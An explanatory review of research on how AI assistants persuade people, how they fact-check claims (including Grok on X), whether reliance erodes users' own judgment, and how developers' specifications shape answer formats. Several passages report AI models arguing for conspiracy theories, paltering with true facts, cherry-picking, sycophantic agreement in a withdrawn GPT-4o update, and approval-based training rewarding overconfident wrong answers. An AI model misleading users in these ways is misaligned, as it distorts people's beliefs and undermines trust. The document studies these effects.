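Sorting explanations into honest and deceptive ones is also difficult. An earlier version of the work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), includes trivia as well as headlines. One of its examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and presents the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are in fact orange. The headline results don't depend on this item, but such an error in the test material could make a correct explanation count as deceptive.

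In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects. An AI based on GPT-4.5 then disputed the correct answer each student was surest of. On average, students were 95% confident in these answers. A one-line message giving a wrong answer changed 17% of them, and a conversation of up to five minutes in favour of the same wrong answer changed 42%. The conversation added both reasons and a chance to reply, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

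In two of their other experiments, being right made the AI more persuasive when people felt they knew something about the question. The students' first conversation was always about a question they had answered confidently. When the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On questions where they had little confidence, being right gave it no detectable advantage. People can apparently use what they know to resist a bad argument.

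Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) report a larger gap in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People taking a quiz for money chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% of the time when it argued for a wrong one. But people who already knew the right answer would have chosen it anyway, so the gap overstates how much more persuasive the truth was.

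### More claims and less accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked about political issues with one of 19 AI models. Models instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that produced more factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

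The instruction to use facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. In one experiment with GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56%.

The false claims probably didn't make these models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model, Llama 3.1 405B, to fabricate information, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded people no better. False claims may instead be a by-product of producing so many claims. If so, a developer could remove the errors without making the assistant less convincing when it is right. But readers can't judge an answer's accuracy by how persuasive it is or how many factual claims it makes.

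Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI moved political attitudes 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. Compared with a control group, people gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

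The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Across the groups in these experiments, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

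This is the best evidence that facts can persuade whether or not they are true, but it comes from disputes about policy. The question of whether to support a policy usually has no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate. The comparison between groups is also only a correlation.

The short replies tested by Costello, Pennycook and Rand contained about a third fewer claims and were no less effective, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the number of claims matters. One possible reason is that a few relevant facts can refute a specific factual belief, whereas people can keep finding new considerations for or against a policy. The conspiracy experiment might also have failed to detect a drop in effectiveness of a few points.

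The political effects faded too. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Corrections about conspiracy theories lasted better over two months. This may be because a good reason to reject a factual claim is still a good reason later, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

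### How true facts mislead

Making every statement accurate would solve only part of the problem. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. In their first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression.

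*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes two common ways to mislead people with true facts. One is cherry-picking, which means presenting the facts that support a story and leaving out available facts that contradict it. The other is omitting the background someone needs to understand a fact, as the makers of the wind turbine poster did when they cut the surrounding sentences. *JANUS* (2026), an evaluation of misleading but factually grounded AI answers, cites research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how people interpret them.

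Suppose ten studies have tested whether a herbal tea improves sleep. Three found that it does and seven found that it doesn't. An assistant accurately quotes only the first three and links to each one.

How far those three studies should move a user depends on how the assistant chose them. Say that a study of this kind supports the claim 70% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false, independently of the others. A user who starts at 50% should then reach very different conclusions:

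- If the assistant picked three studies at random and all supported the claim, the odds are (0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7, a probability of about 93%.
- If the assistant searched the ten for three that supported the claim, the user has learned only that at least three did. The chance of that is 99.8% if the claim is true and 61.7% if it is false. The odds are 0.998/0.617 = 1.6, a probability of about 62%.
- If the user also learns that the other seven studies found no benefit, the odds are (0.7/0.3)³ × (0.3/0.7)⁷ = 0.03, a probability of about 3%.

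The same three quotations can therefore justify strong belief or almost none. Source links let users check that a quotation is genuine, but not how the assistant selected it. To judge that, users need to know what the assistant searched for and what opposing evidence it found. A sentence such as "Three of the ten studies found a benefit" would help users more than a fourth supporting quotation.

### Checks that researchers have tested

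Telling the AI to argue accurately is the simplest check. In the experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, this instruction cut the rise in belief by roughly two thirds, while arguments against the theories stayed about as effective. Part of the reason is that the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those failed conversations, where the AI often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. This check depends on whoever writes the AI's instructions, so it can reduce accidental harm but won't stop someone who wants to mislead.

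A second AI can also reverse the increase in false belief. After the AI without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, another AI rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. The correction also worked with standard GPT-4o.

These conditions favored a correction, because participants learned that the first AI had misled them and the second AI answered immediately. Ordinarily, a user would have to think to ask for a second opinion.

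Opposing arguments also helped in the COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues tested. But they can expose a misleading selection of facts only if the AI arguing the other side looks for what the first answer left out.

The evidence on whether access to sources helps people judge an AI's claims is less direct. In experiments where the AI made ordinary mistakes, links and passages helped people reject wrong answers, although many people trusted citations they never opened. Jones et al. and Liu et al. told participants not to consult outside sources, so their results measure how persuasive an AI is when people don't look anything up. A better test would have the AI argue for true and false claims using real quotations, and let only some participants search. It should include cases where the AI leaves out the best opposing evidence.

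*Just the Facts* found that warning people about the AI's aims made no clear difference, so a warning may not be enough. But the AI in that study was arguing for the accurate side, so the result doesn't show whether a warning would help against false claims.

Learning the right answers gives people a better reason to be wary. In the experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues had the AI argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or in none of them, and then for a wrong answer in the fifth. When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI persuaded 67% of them in the fifth if it had been right in the first four, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance. Four wrong answers had not made these students detectably more sceptical, because nobody had told them that the answers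 were wrong.

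## What users can judge on their own afterwards

Someone can discuss the news with an AI for a month, get the right answer every time, and still be no better at recognising a false story on their own. A user who remembers that a poster about wind turbines is misleading may not know how to judge a similar claim about solar panels. A user who does know how may stop checking claims themselves because asking the assistant is quicker. Researchers therefore need separate measures of whether users remember the correction, whether they can judge new claims, and whether they still check claims themselves.

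### Remembering the correction

The effect of a correction can last. In the 2024 conspiracy theory experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, it lasted for two months. But testing people again on the same claims can mislead, because people tend to find a false claim more believable when they have seen it before. *Althea* points out that the results of such a test reflect both this familiarity and whatever people learned.

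How people get information also affects what they take away from it. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, they randomly assigned people to learn about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either an AI model or ordinary Google results, and then to write advice to a friend. Those who used the AI felt they had learned less, put less effort into the advice, and wrote shorter, more generic advice with less factual content.

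Melumad's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* reports that the difference remained when both groups saw identical facts, and when everyone used Google and only the format changed, from ordinary links to an AI Overview. This is probably because people learn from the work of reading several pages and putting them together, which a summary does for them.

Melumad and Yun measured the advice people wrote but did not test whether they could judge a disputed claim. Someone who wants to know whether turbines produce more energy than it takes to make them may need only one fact, and Melumad recommends AI for quick factual questions. Their result matters more when users will have to explain the answer to someone who disagrees.

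### Four weeks of conversations with an AI

Rani and colleagues followed 67 British and American adults for four weeks to see whether an AI that corrected them would also teach them to recognise fake news. Participants completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session they judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two fake, then discussed each one with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without the AI.

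The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could search Google. Rani and colleagues had removed the six items it got wrong in testing, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the results.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with just before | +21.3 |
| Before the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 |
| After the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |

The AI helped people a lot while they were using it, but their unassisted accuracy right after using it was much lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling real from fake. A greater tendency to call everything real would not explain this on its own, because it would also have raised accuracy on real items.

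Accuracy before each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not just spent half an hour with a chatbot. It fell by 6.8 points, though this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7). After eight conversations with an AI that had the correct answers, the data are consistent with anything from a substantial loss of skill to a very small gain.

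The chatbot's instructions may be partly responsible. Rani and colleagues told it to persuade people of the right answer rather than teach them how to find it. In one conversation, a participant correctly suspected that an item about the World Economic Forum in Davos was fake. The chatbot answered six questions about the forum, including who founded it and why, but didn't mention the picture or the headline's loaded wording. The participant's confidence rose from 60% to 75%, but nothing in the conversation would have helped them recognize another fake.

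### Other explanations for the decline

The experiment had no group that judged the same items without an AI, so it can't show that the AI caused the decline. Rani and colleagues acknowledge this, and Trattner (2026) makes the same criticism in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*.

Participants may have been tired, since they made their last judgments at the end of a 40-minute session, and in weeks 2 and 4 this part included two extra items they had seen before. Tiredness would have affected week 0 too, so it explains the decline only if people tired more, or cared less, in the later sessions. This is plausible because they were repeating the same task for a fixed payment. Rani and colleagues suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence on the AI contributed, because people did not show a comparable decline at the start of later sessions.

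The fakes may also have been harder to spot in week 4. There were only 49 items, and the statistical model adjusted for differences between participants but not between items. A few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could have produced the same pattern. A comparison group that saw the same items on the same schedule would have helped rule out both explanations.

Rani and colleagues also had another AI model label the conversations for 21 strategies the chatbot used, then calculated how strongly each strategy correlated with people's accuracy on fake items. The correlation coefficient *r* runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. For guiding questions, such as asking what details the user could verify, *r* was 0.46 with accuracy before the AI conversations, −0.18 with accuracy during them and 0.29 with accuracy afterwards.

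Danry, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that AIs that ask questions are better than AIs that give answers at helping people learn to discern the truth. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because it did not randomly assign participants to a chatbot that asked questions or one that gave answers.

The 0.46 correlation is especially hard to interpret because people made those judgments before that day's conversation. The chatbot saw each person's first answer, then argued against it if it was wrong and reinforced it if it was right. People who were good at spotting fakes therefore needed less correction, which may have left more room for questions. This could also explain why giving away the answer at the start was correlated with lower accuracy beforehand (*r* = −0.31), since the chatbot had more reason to do so when people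 were wrong.

Accuracy afterwards is less prone to this problem, but people who start out as good judges are likely to remain so. The reported percentages also imply that the correlations are based on 48 observations, only eight of them without guiding questions. With 21 strategies and three measures of accuracy, chance could produce about three correlations with p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The correlation of 0.29 had a p-value of 0.047, just under that threshold.

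### Experiments with comparison groups

The 961-person experiment in *Althea* is a better test of whether AI fact-checking teaches people to judge new claims. One group explored evidence with an AI's guidance and received no verdict. Another received a verdict with supporting evidence, and a third read unrelated news. Ten days later, everyone judged new claims without the AI.

Both AI groups improved a lot while they had the system, but on the new claims neither did detectably better than the people who had read unrelated news. Withholding the verdict therefore had no detectable benefit. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI* (2022) gives a reason to expect a benefit, citing research on navigation aids in which people who were given information but not instructions processed it actively and learned from it. The guided group may have learned little because the AI still found and organised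 the evidence.

A fourth group searched for evidence themselves, following written guidance, and did much better on the new claims than the other three. But the researchers added this group in a later phase, so its members may already have differed from the others. The guidance may also have taught them something the AI groups never saw. The result suggests that people learn to check claims by practising, but a fully randomised experiment would need to confirm this.

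The comparison with unrelated news is also somewhat reassuring about the decline that Rani and colleagues found. If using an AI to check claims damaged people's judgment, the AI groups should have done worse than people who had only read the news, but they did not do detectably worse. However, they used the AI for much less than a month.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) directly compares answers with hints in mathematics. In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand Turkish high school students worked on practice problems using a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that gave hints, or textbooks and notes alone. Whole classes were assigned to the same kind of help. Students then took an exam on similar problems without any help. The scores below combine the estimates and averages in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can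 Harm Learning*.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Standard chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

Students who had used the standard chatbot did about 17% worse on the exam than those with no AI, although they did not think they had learned less. Hints prevented nearly all of this loss, but did not raise exam scores above those of students with no AI.

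The chatbot that gave hints also had the correct solutions, while the standard one gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Wrong answers were probably not the main reason students did worse on the exam, because their loss was not detectably larger on problems where the chatbot had made more logical errors in the matching practice problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the standard chatbot as a "crutch", asking for answers instead of working on the problems.

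Later experiments support that explanation, because the AI they used had the correct solutions. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In their larger experiment on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 71% of those problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 77%. In an experiment on reading comprehension, which is closer to judging evidence, the figures were 76% and 89%.

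Some participants could use GPT-5 while working on fraction problems. When they later worked without it, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, and those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use GPT-5, so other differences between these groups may explain the gap, although their scores on an earlier test were similar.

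AI help can also improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. People who got ChatGPT's hints learned more than those who got no help. *The calculator analogy*, an article about learning with AI models, cites four reviews from 2025 that combined many studies and found mostly positive effects on learning, though with important caveats.

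### How far the classroom results apply

Using an AI can displace practice only if the person would otherwise have practised. A student who does not use AI for a fractions problem still has to solve it, but someone who does not ask an assistant about the wind turbine poster may scroll past it.

Trattner therefore recommends comparing AI users both with people who check claims without AI and with people who get no extra practice. People could learn less from using an assistant than from doing the research themselves, but more than from doing nothing. Without an assistant, people would probably not look into most passing questions at all, but a journalist or student who would have done the research could miss out on more learning by using one.

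The classroom experiments also don't establish a lasting loss, because Bastani and colleagues gave their exam in the same session as the practice, and Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes. A drop in accuracy without the AI may not even be a loss of skill. Someone who scores 80% with an AI and 60% without it may have scored 60% before using one.

Trattner proposes randomly assigning people to one of two groups. One group would see the AI's verdict and explanation before judging a claim. The other would see evidence and commit to a judgment before getting the same verdict and explanation. After a delay, both groups would judge new claims without the AI. This would show whether people learn more from the evidence-first procedure as a whole, but not whether the evidence or the commitment was responsible.

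### Whether people keep checking

Users may still be able to check claims but do so less. In one experiment, Melumad and Yun used a version of ChatGPT that put live web links beside its summaries. Melumad reports that once people had the summary, they were not motivated to look further into the sources. They still gained shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary search results.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often people skipped a problem instead of trying it. After losing the AI, people skipped 8% of the reading problems, compared with 1% for those who had never had it. In the larger fractions experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants earned the same whether they tried or not, and they had just lost the AI without explanation, so some of the skipping may have been due to irritation.

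In the four-week experiment, words of agreement with the AI became more common in people's messages, rising from 20.9% to 28.5%. But Rani and colleagues counted keywords, and their list for agreement included "okay" and "yes", which people also use to move a conversation along. How often people questioned the AI did not clearly change between weeks 0 and 4. One participant said the chatbot had done the cross-checking, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

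If people are passive during an experiment, that doesn't show that they check claims less in daily life. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to randomly vary the kind of answer each person's assistant gives and record, with permission, how often people look up claims on their own devices over several months.

### If the AI is always available

Losing a skill may not matter if nobody needs it. Most people have a calculator on their phone and do not worry about their long division. If an AI is always available and judges claims better than its users do, they could do something else with the time it would take to stay in practice.

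This reply is stronger for calculators than for AI assistants, because calculators almost never get a sum wrong. Bastani and colleagues argue that users of a fallible AI need enough skill to check its output. But people often fail to catch an AI's errors even when they have kept their skills, so preserving those skills would prevent only some of the harm. People also need some judgment to decide when to ask. A user who sees nothing odd in a false headline won't consult an assistant, however good it is.

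A different argument for independent judgment concerns groups, such as juries and electorates. If everyone consults the same AI, everyone makes the same mistakes. If people judge independently, their mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a claim is true, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are, and the chance of this is:

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101, or about 98%

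Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* people are right. If all 101 instead copy one AI that is right 90% of the time, the majority is also right 90% of the time. The independent group is more reliable, even though each of its members is much less accurate than the AI. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem.

The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

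| How the 101 people judge | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
| All copy an AI that is right 90% of the time | 90% |
| 21 copy the AI and 80 judge independently at 60% | 93% |
| Independently, each right 55% of the time | 84% |
| Independently, each right 45% of the time | 16% |
| Each right 65% of the time on most questions, but 40% on a fifth of them | 80% |

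For the group to match the AI, each person has to be right about 56% of the time. On questions that mislead most people, such as the trivia Kim and colleagues selected, the majority of a large group of people answering independently is almost certain to be wrong.

Their mistakes also have to be unrelated. In the last row, people still average 60%, but on a fifth of the questions something like a widely shared rumour misleads most of them. The majority then does worse than the AI. People who read the same newspapers and posts are closer to this case than to the first row, so 98% is much too high for many public disputes.

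The example also assumes that only the majority's decision matters. For private decisions, copying the AI is much better, because about 91 of the 101 people would be right on average, compared with about 61 if they each judged alone. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine gains nothing from other people's independent judgments unless they can find out what those judgments were.

When a group does decide together, a minority who copy the AI's answer can remove the benefit. If 21 of 101 people copy it, the chance that the majority is right falls from 98% to 93%. If 41 copy it, the chance falls to 90%, because the other 60 can almost never outvote them when the AI is wrong.

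Supporters of relying on AI can answer that an independent check need not come from a person. If three AIs were each right 90% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, their majority answer would be right about 97% of the time. But assistants can rely on the same mistaken source, so consulting three may be little better than consulting one.

Assistants also depend on people who investigate claims and publish what they find. The tests of news chatbots suggest that AI does better when reliable sources are available. Journalists, researchers and fact-checkers therefore have a reason to keep the skill of checking claims without AI, but not everyone who asks about a poster needs to practise it.

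## What assistants do now and what defaults have been proposed

Few users tell an assistant how to answer a dispute, so most users get the kind of answer its developer trained it to give. Some developers publish descriptions of how they want their assistants to behave. There is also good evidence of how one assistant, Grok, actually behaves, because it answers questions publicly on the social network X.

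### What developers ask for

In the October 2025 version of its public Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should answer different kinds of question. A model asked whether the Earth is flat should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. If the question is whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should usually give the relevant context without taking a stance. OpenAI also tells its models to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view.

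Many topics fall between these cases. On those topics, OpenAI says a model should give the strongest arguments for each position and divide its attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This resembles weight-of-evidence reporting, but it also counts acceptance, which may not match the evidence. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify how much space to give a claim that half the public believes but almost no evidence supports.

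A model may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it should not try to persuade the user. This rule may change an answer's tone more than its effect on what the user believes. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told an AI to inform people instead of persuading them, belief in conspiracy theories fell as much as it did when the AI was told to persuade.

OpenAI also wants the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. A model can acknowledge why someone holds a view, but should not change its answer to agree with them. In August 2026 the company revised the Spec to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested that February had often accepted a false detail in a question.

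OpenAI ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. It says models should express doubt whenever that doubt ought to affect what the user does, and be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. They should use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and give percentages only if the user asks. But people vary widely in how they interpret these everyday phrases.

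OpenAI wants its assistant to answer medical questions with information instead of a definitive diagnosis. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved answer names the most common cause, lists some others and explains when to see a doctor. The rejected answer is just a diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension."

OpenAI discourages its models from asking users unnecessary questions. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York, state that assumption and answer. Asking which Rochester they mean counts as a mistake. An assistant that responded to every factual question by asking another would break this rule.

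Users can change some of these defaults without meaning to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity, while a model can adjust weaker defaults, such as tone, to fit the conversation. The section on expressing uncertainty is one of the weaker defaults, so a user who seems impatient with caveats might get fewer of them. A firmer rule against misleading people still requires the model to make its uncertainty clear when needed.

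Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It also asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when a scientific or government body takes a different position. Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Claude can do this and still give a verdict if it explains enough of its reasoning for users to be able to disagree.

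xAI, which makes Grok, published instructions for Grok's replies on X in May 2025. They told the model to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The three companies thus give established sources different amounts of weight, which could matter more than the format of an answer when a government agency and a medical association disagree.

### What Grok does on X

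OpenAI describes its Model Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. Researchers need an assistant's answers to ordinary users to see how it handles disputed claims. On X, anyone can read such answers.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*.

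In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) report a higher share of verification requests, 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. They used an AI model to sort messages in many languages by purpose, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Another 36.6% of messages asked for information, and 12.5% were classed as debate, which included questions such as "Who is right?" About 80% of all requests were replies in existing conversations.

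In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected a 10% sample of posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok to check something, 47,899 in all. Of the 24,439 questioned posts for which they had an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0%, and declined to judge 2.1%. Clear verdicts may be more common than this, because the AI that sorted the answers labelled them "mixed" more often than human coders did.

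Only 30.4% of the Grok answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. Grok therefore usually gives a verdict with an explanation, and most users who want to check it have to start their own search.

When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it called the post true 51.4% of the time, compared with 8% of verdicts from 39 professional fact-checking organisations. Fact-checkers tend to choose false claims to investigate, whereas Grok answers whatever people ask. Wisconsin Watch, which also answers readers' questions, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked as true. An assistant that is good only at spotting false claims would fail many of the people who consult it. GPT-3.5 had this weakness with true headlines in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues.

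Grok is also much faster than X's Community Notes, the system in which users write and rate corrections. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts users asked Grok about, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. X does not display notes that confirm a post, however helpful raters find them.

The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's verdicts, which may be wrong. Among sampled claims that Perplexity's search model could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. *@Grok Is This True?* found less agreement. The Grok and Perplexity bots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other called it false. This second comparison covers an earlier period and includes posts on which Grok gave no clear verdict, which probably explains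 part of the gap.

Comparing Grok with human fact-checkers also leaves its accuracy uncertain. Wack and Warren describe a later version of the study by Renault and colleagues, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. When posts are this hard to classify, low agreement can reflect uncertainty about the right label as well as mistakes by the AI.

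Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were more often Republican and people who asked Perplexity were more often Democratic, so two people in a dispute may trust different assistants.

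Most of the people who need a public verdict may also never see it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that was viewed more than 6.8 million times. The person who uploaded it insisted it was real and tagged Grok, which contradicted them. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies typically reach only small audiences.

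### Why developers might favour confident answers

Developers train assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. When raters can't tell whether an answer is right, they have to judge it by other qualities, such as how clear it sounds or whether they agree with it. OpenAI acknowledges that people tend to prefer answers that match their own political views, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*.

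In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to agree with users. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened its safeguards against flattery.

A hypothetical example shows how ratings could also reward overconfidence. Suppose an AI is right on 60% of a set of difficult questions. Users approve of 90% of its confident answers unless they notice a mistake, in which case they never approve. They approve of 75% of hedged answers, whether right or wrong. If users notice a share *d* of the mistakes, their approval of confident answers is:

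0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × (1 − *d*) × 0.9

If users notice a quarter of the mistakes, they would approve of 81% of the confident answers, so training on approval would favour these answers even though 40% of them are wrong. It would favour hedged answers only if users noticed more than about 42% of the mistakes.

The medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues lends some support to the assumption that people like hedged answers less, but only for first-person hedges.

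OpenAI has changed its models to suit user preferences, according to its release notes. In January 2026 it reduced the time one model spent thinking because users preferred faster responses. In March it announced that another model would give fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", in response to feedback. Cutting needless caveats improves an answer, and so does cutting overly declarative phrasing, which is a form of overconfidence. But users can see that an answer is quicker or shorter much more easily than they can see that it has become less reliable.

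Feedback can also work against commercial tricks. Later in March, OpenAI reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which encourage people to keep chatting. The company has committed to optimising answers for users' benefit instead of for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders would find it hard to check this from the answers alone, since a confident, fluent answer can serve either aim.

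### A disputed health claim

The proposed defaults are easier to compare when applied to a single claim. In September 2025, US president Donald Trump told pregnant women to avoid paracetamol (Tylenol), linking it to autism. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists continued to support its use for pain and fever in pregnancy.

A 2024 study by Ahlqvist and colleagues covered nearly 2.5 million Swedish children. Those whose mothers had used paracetamol during pregnancy were diagnosed with autism at a rate about 5% higher than other children. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared siblings. Siblings share parents and many of their genes, so this comparison removes many of the family differences that could produce a misleading link. The study's main weakness is that its records showed only 7.5% of mothers using the drug, far fewer than in most other studies. If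 many users went unrecorded, the study could have missed a small effect.

If the claim is false, a woman who believes it may leave a high fever untreated, which carries its own risks. If it is true, telling women it is false would expose children to an avoidable risk.

### Verdict first, with evidence beneath

Under this default, the assistant states its verdict in the first sentence, then gives the most important evidence and the best reason for doubt. Asked whether taking paracetamol during pregnancy causes autism, it might answer: "Probably not. Children exposed to paracetamol in the womb are diagnosed with autism slightly more often, but a large Swedish study found no difference between siblings who were exposed and those who weren't. That study may have missed some women who took the drug." The assistant would then quote the study and link to it.

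When the verdict comes first, people who read only one sentence still get an answer, and those who want to check it can read on. This order also suits the question, since someone who asks "is this true?" is asking for a verdict. Users spend almost no extra time if the verdict is right. But if it is wrong, they read the mistake before any evidence against it, and in the experiments many people followed wrong verdicts even when they could see the evidence.

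The "verdict first" default also depends on the assistant following the verdict with evidence. Grok's replies on X show how easily an assistant can give a verdict with only a vague mention of reports.

### Evidence first, with a verdict on request

Here the assistant restates the claim, shows a few passages, including the strongest one on each side, and explains how it chose them. It then offers to give its own conclusion. For the paracetamol claim, it would show the 5% difference, the sibling comparison and the figure for recorded use, then ask whether the user wants its conclusion.

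Showing the evidence before the verdict lets users form a view before the AI influences them, and gives two people who trust different assistants the same passages to discuss. It also makes the AI look for evidence before it answers, which can improve its judgment. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* found that models judged claims better when given a database of fact-checks. An assistant could get this last benefit under any default by searching first, even if its answer opens with the verdict.

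Giving the evidence first and offering the verdict separately takes the user more time and effort. Someone with a fever late at night has to read about a study of Swedish siblings and send a second message to learn whether the drug is probably safe. Many users would not know why a comparison of siblings deserves more weight than a comparison of all children, so the assistant would have to explain, and the explanation would already suggest a verdict. The people who would benefit most from the verdict may also not ask for it.

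### A format that changes with confidence, stakes and aim

An assistant could instead choose the format for each question. It would estimate how likely its verdict is to be right and how serious a mistake would be, and work out what the user wants to do with the answer. Si and colleagues suggest a simple version of this, which switches between explanations and source passages.

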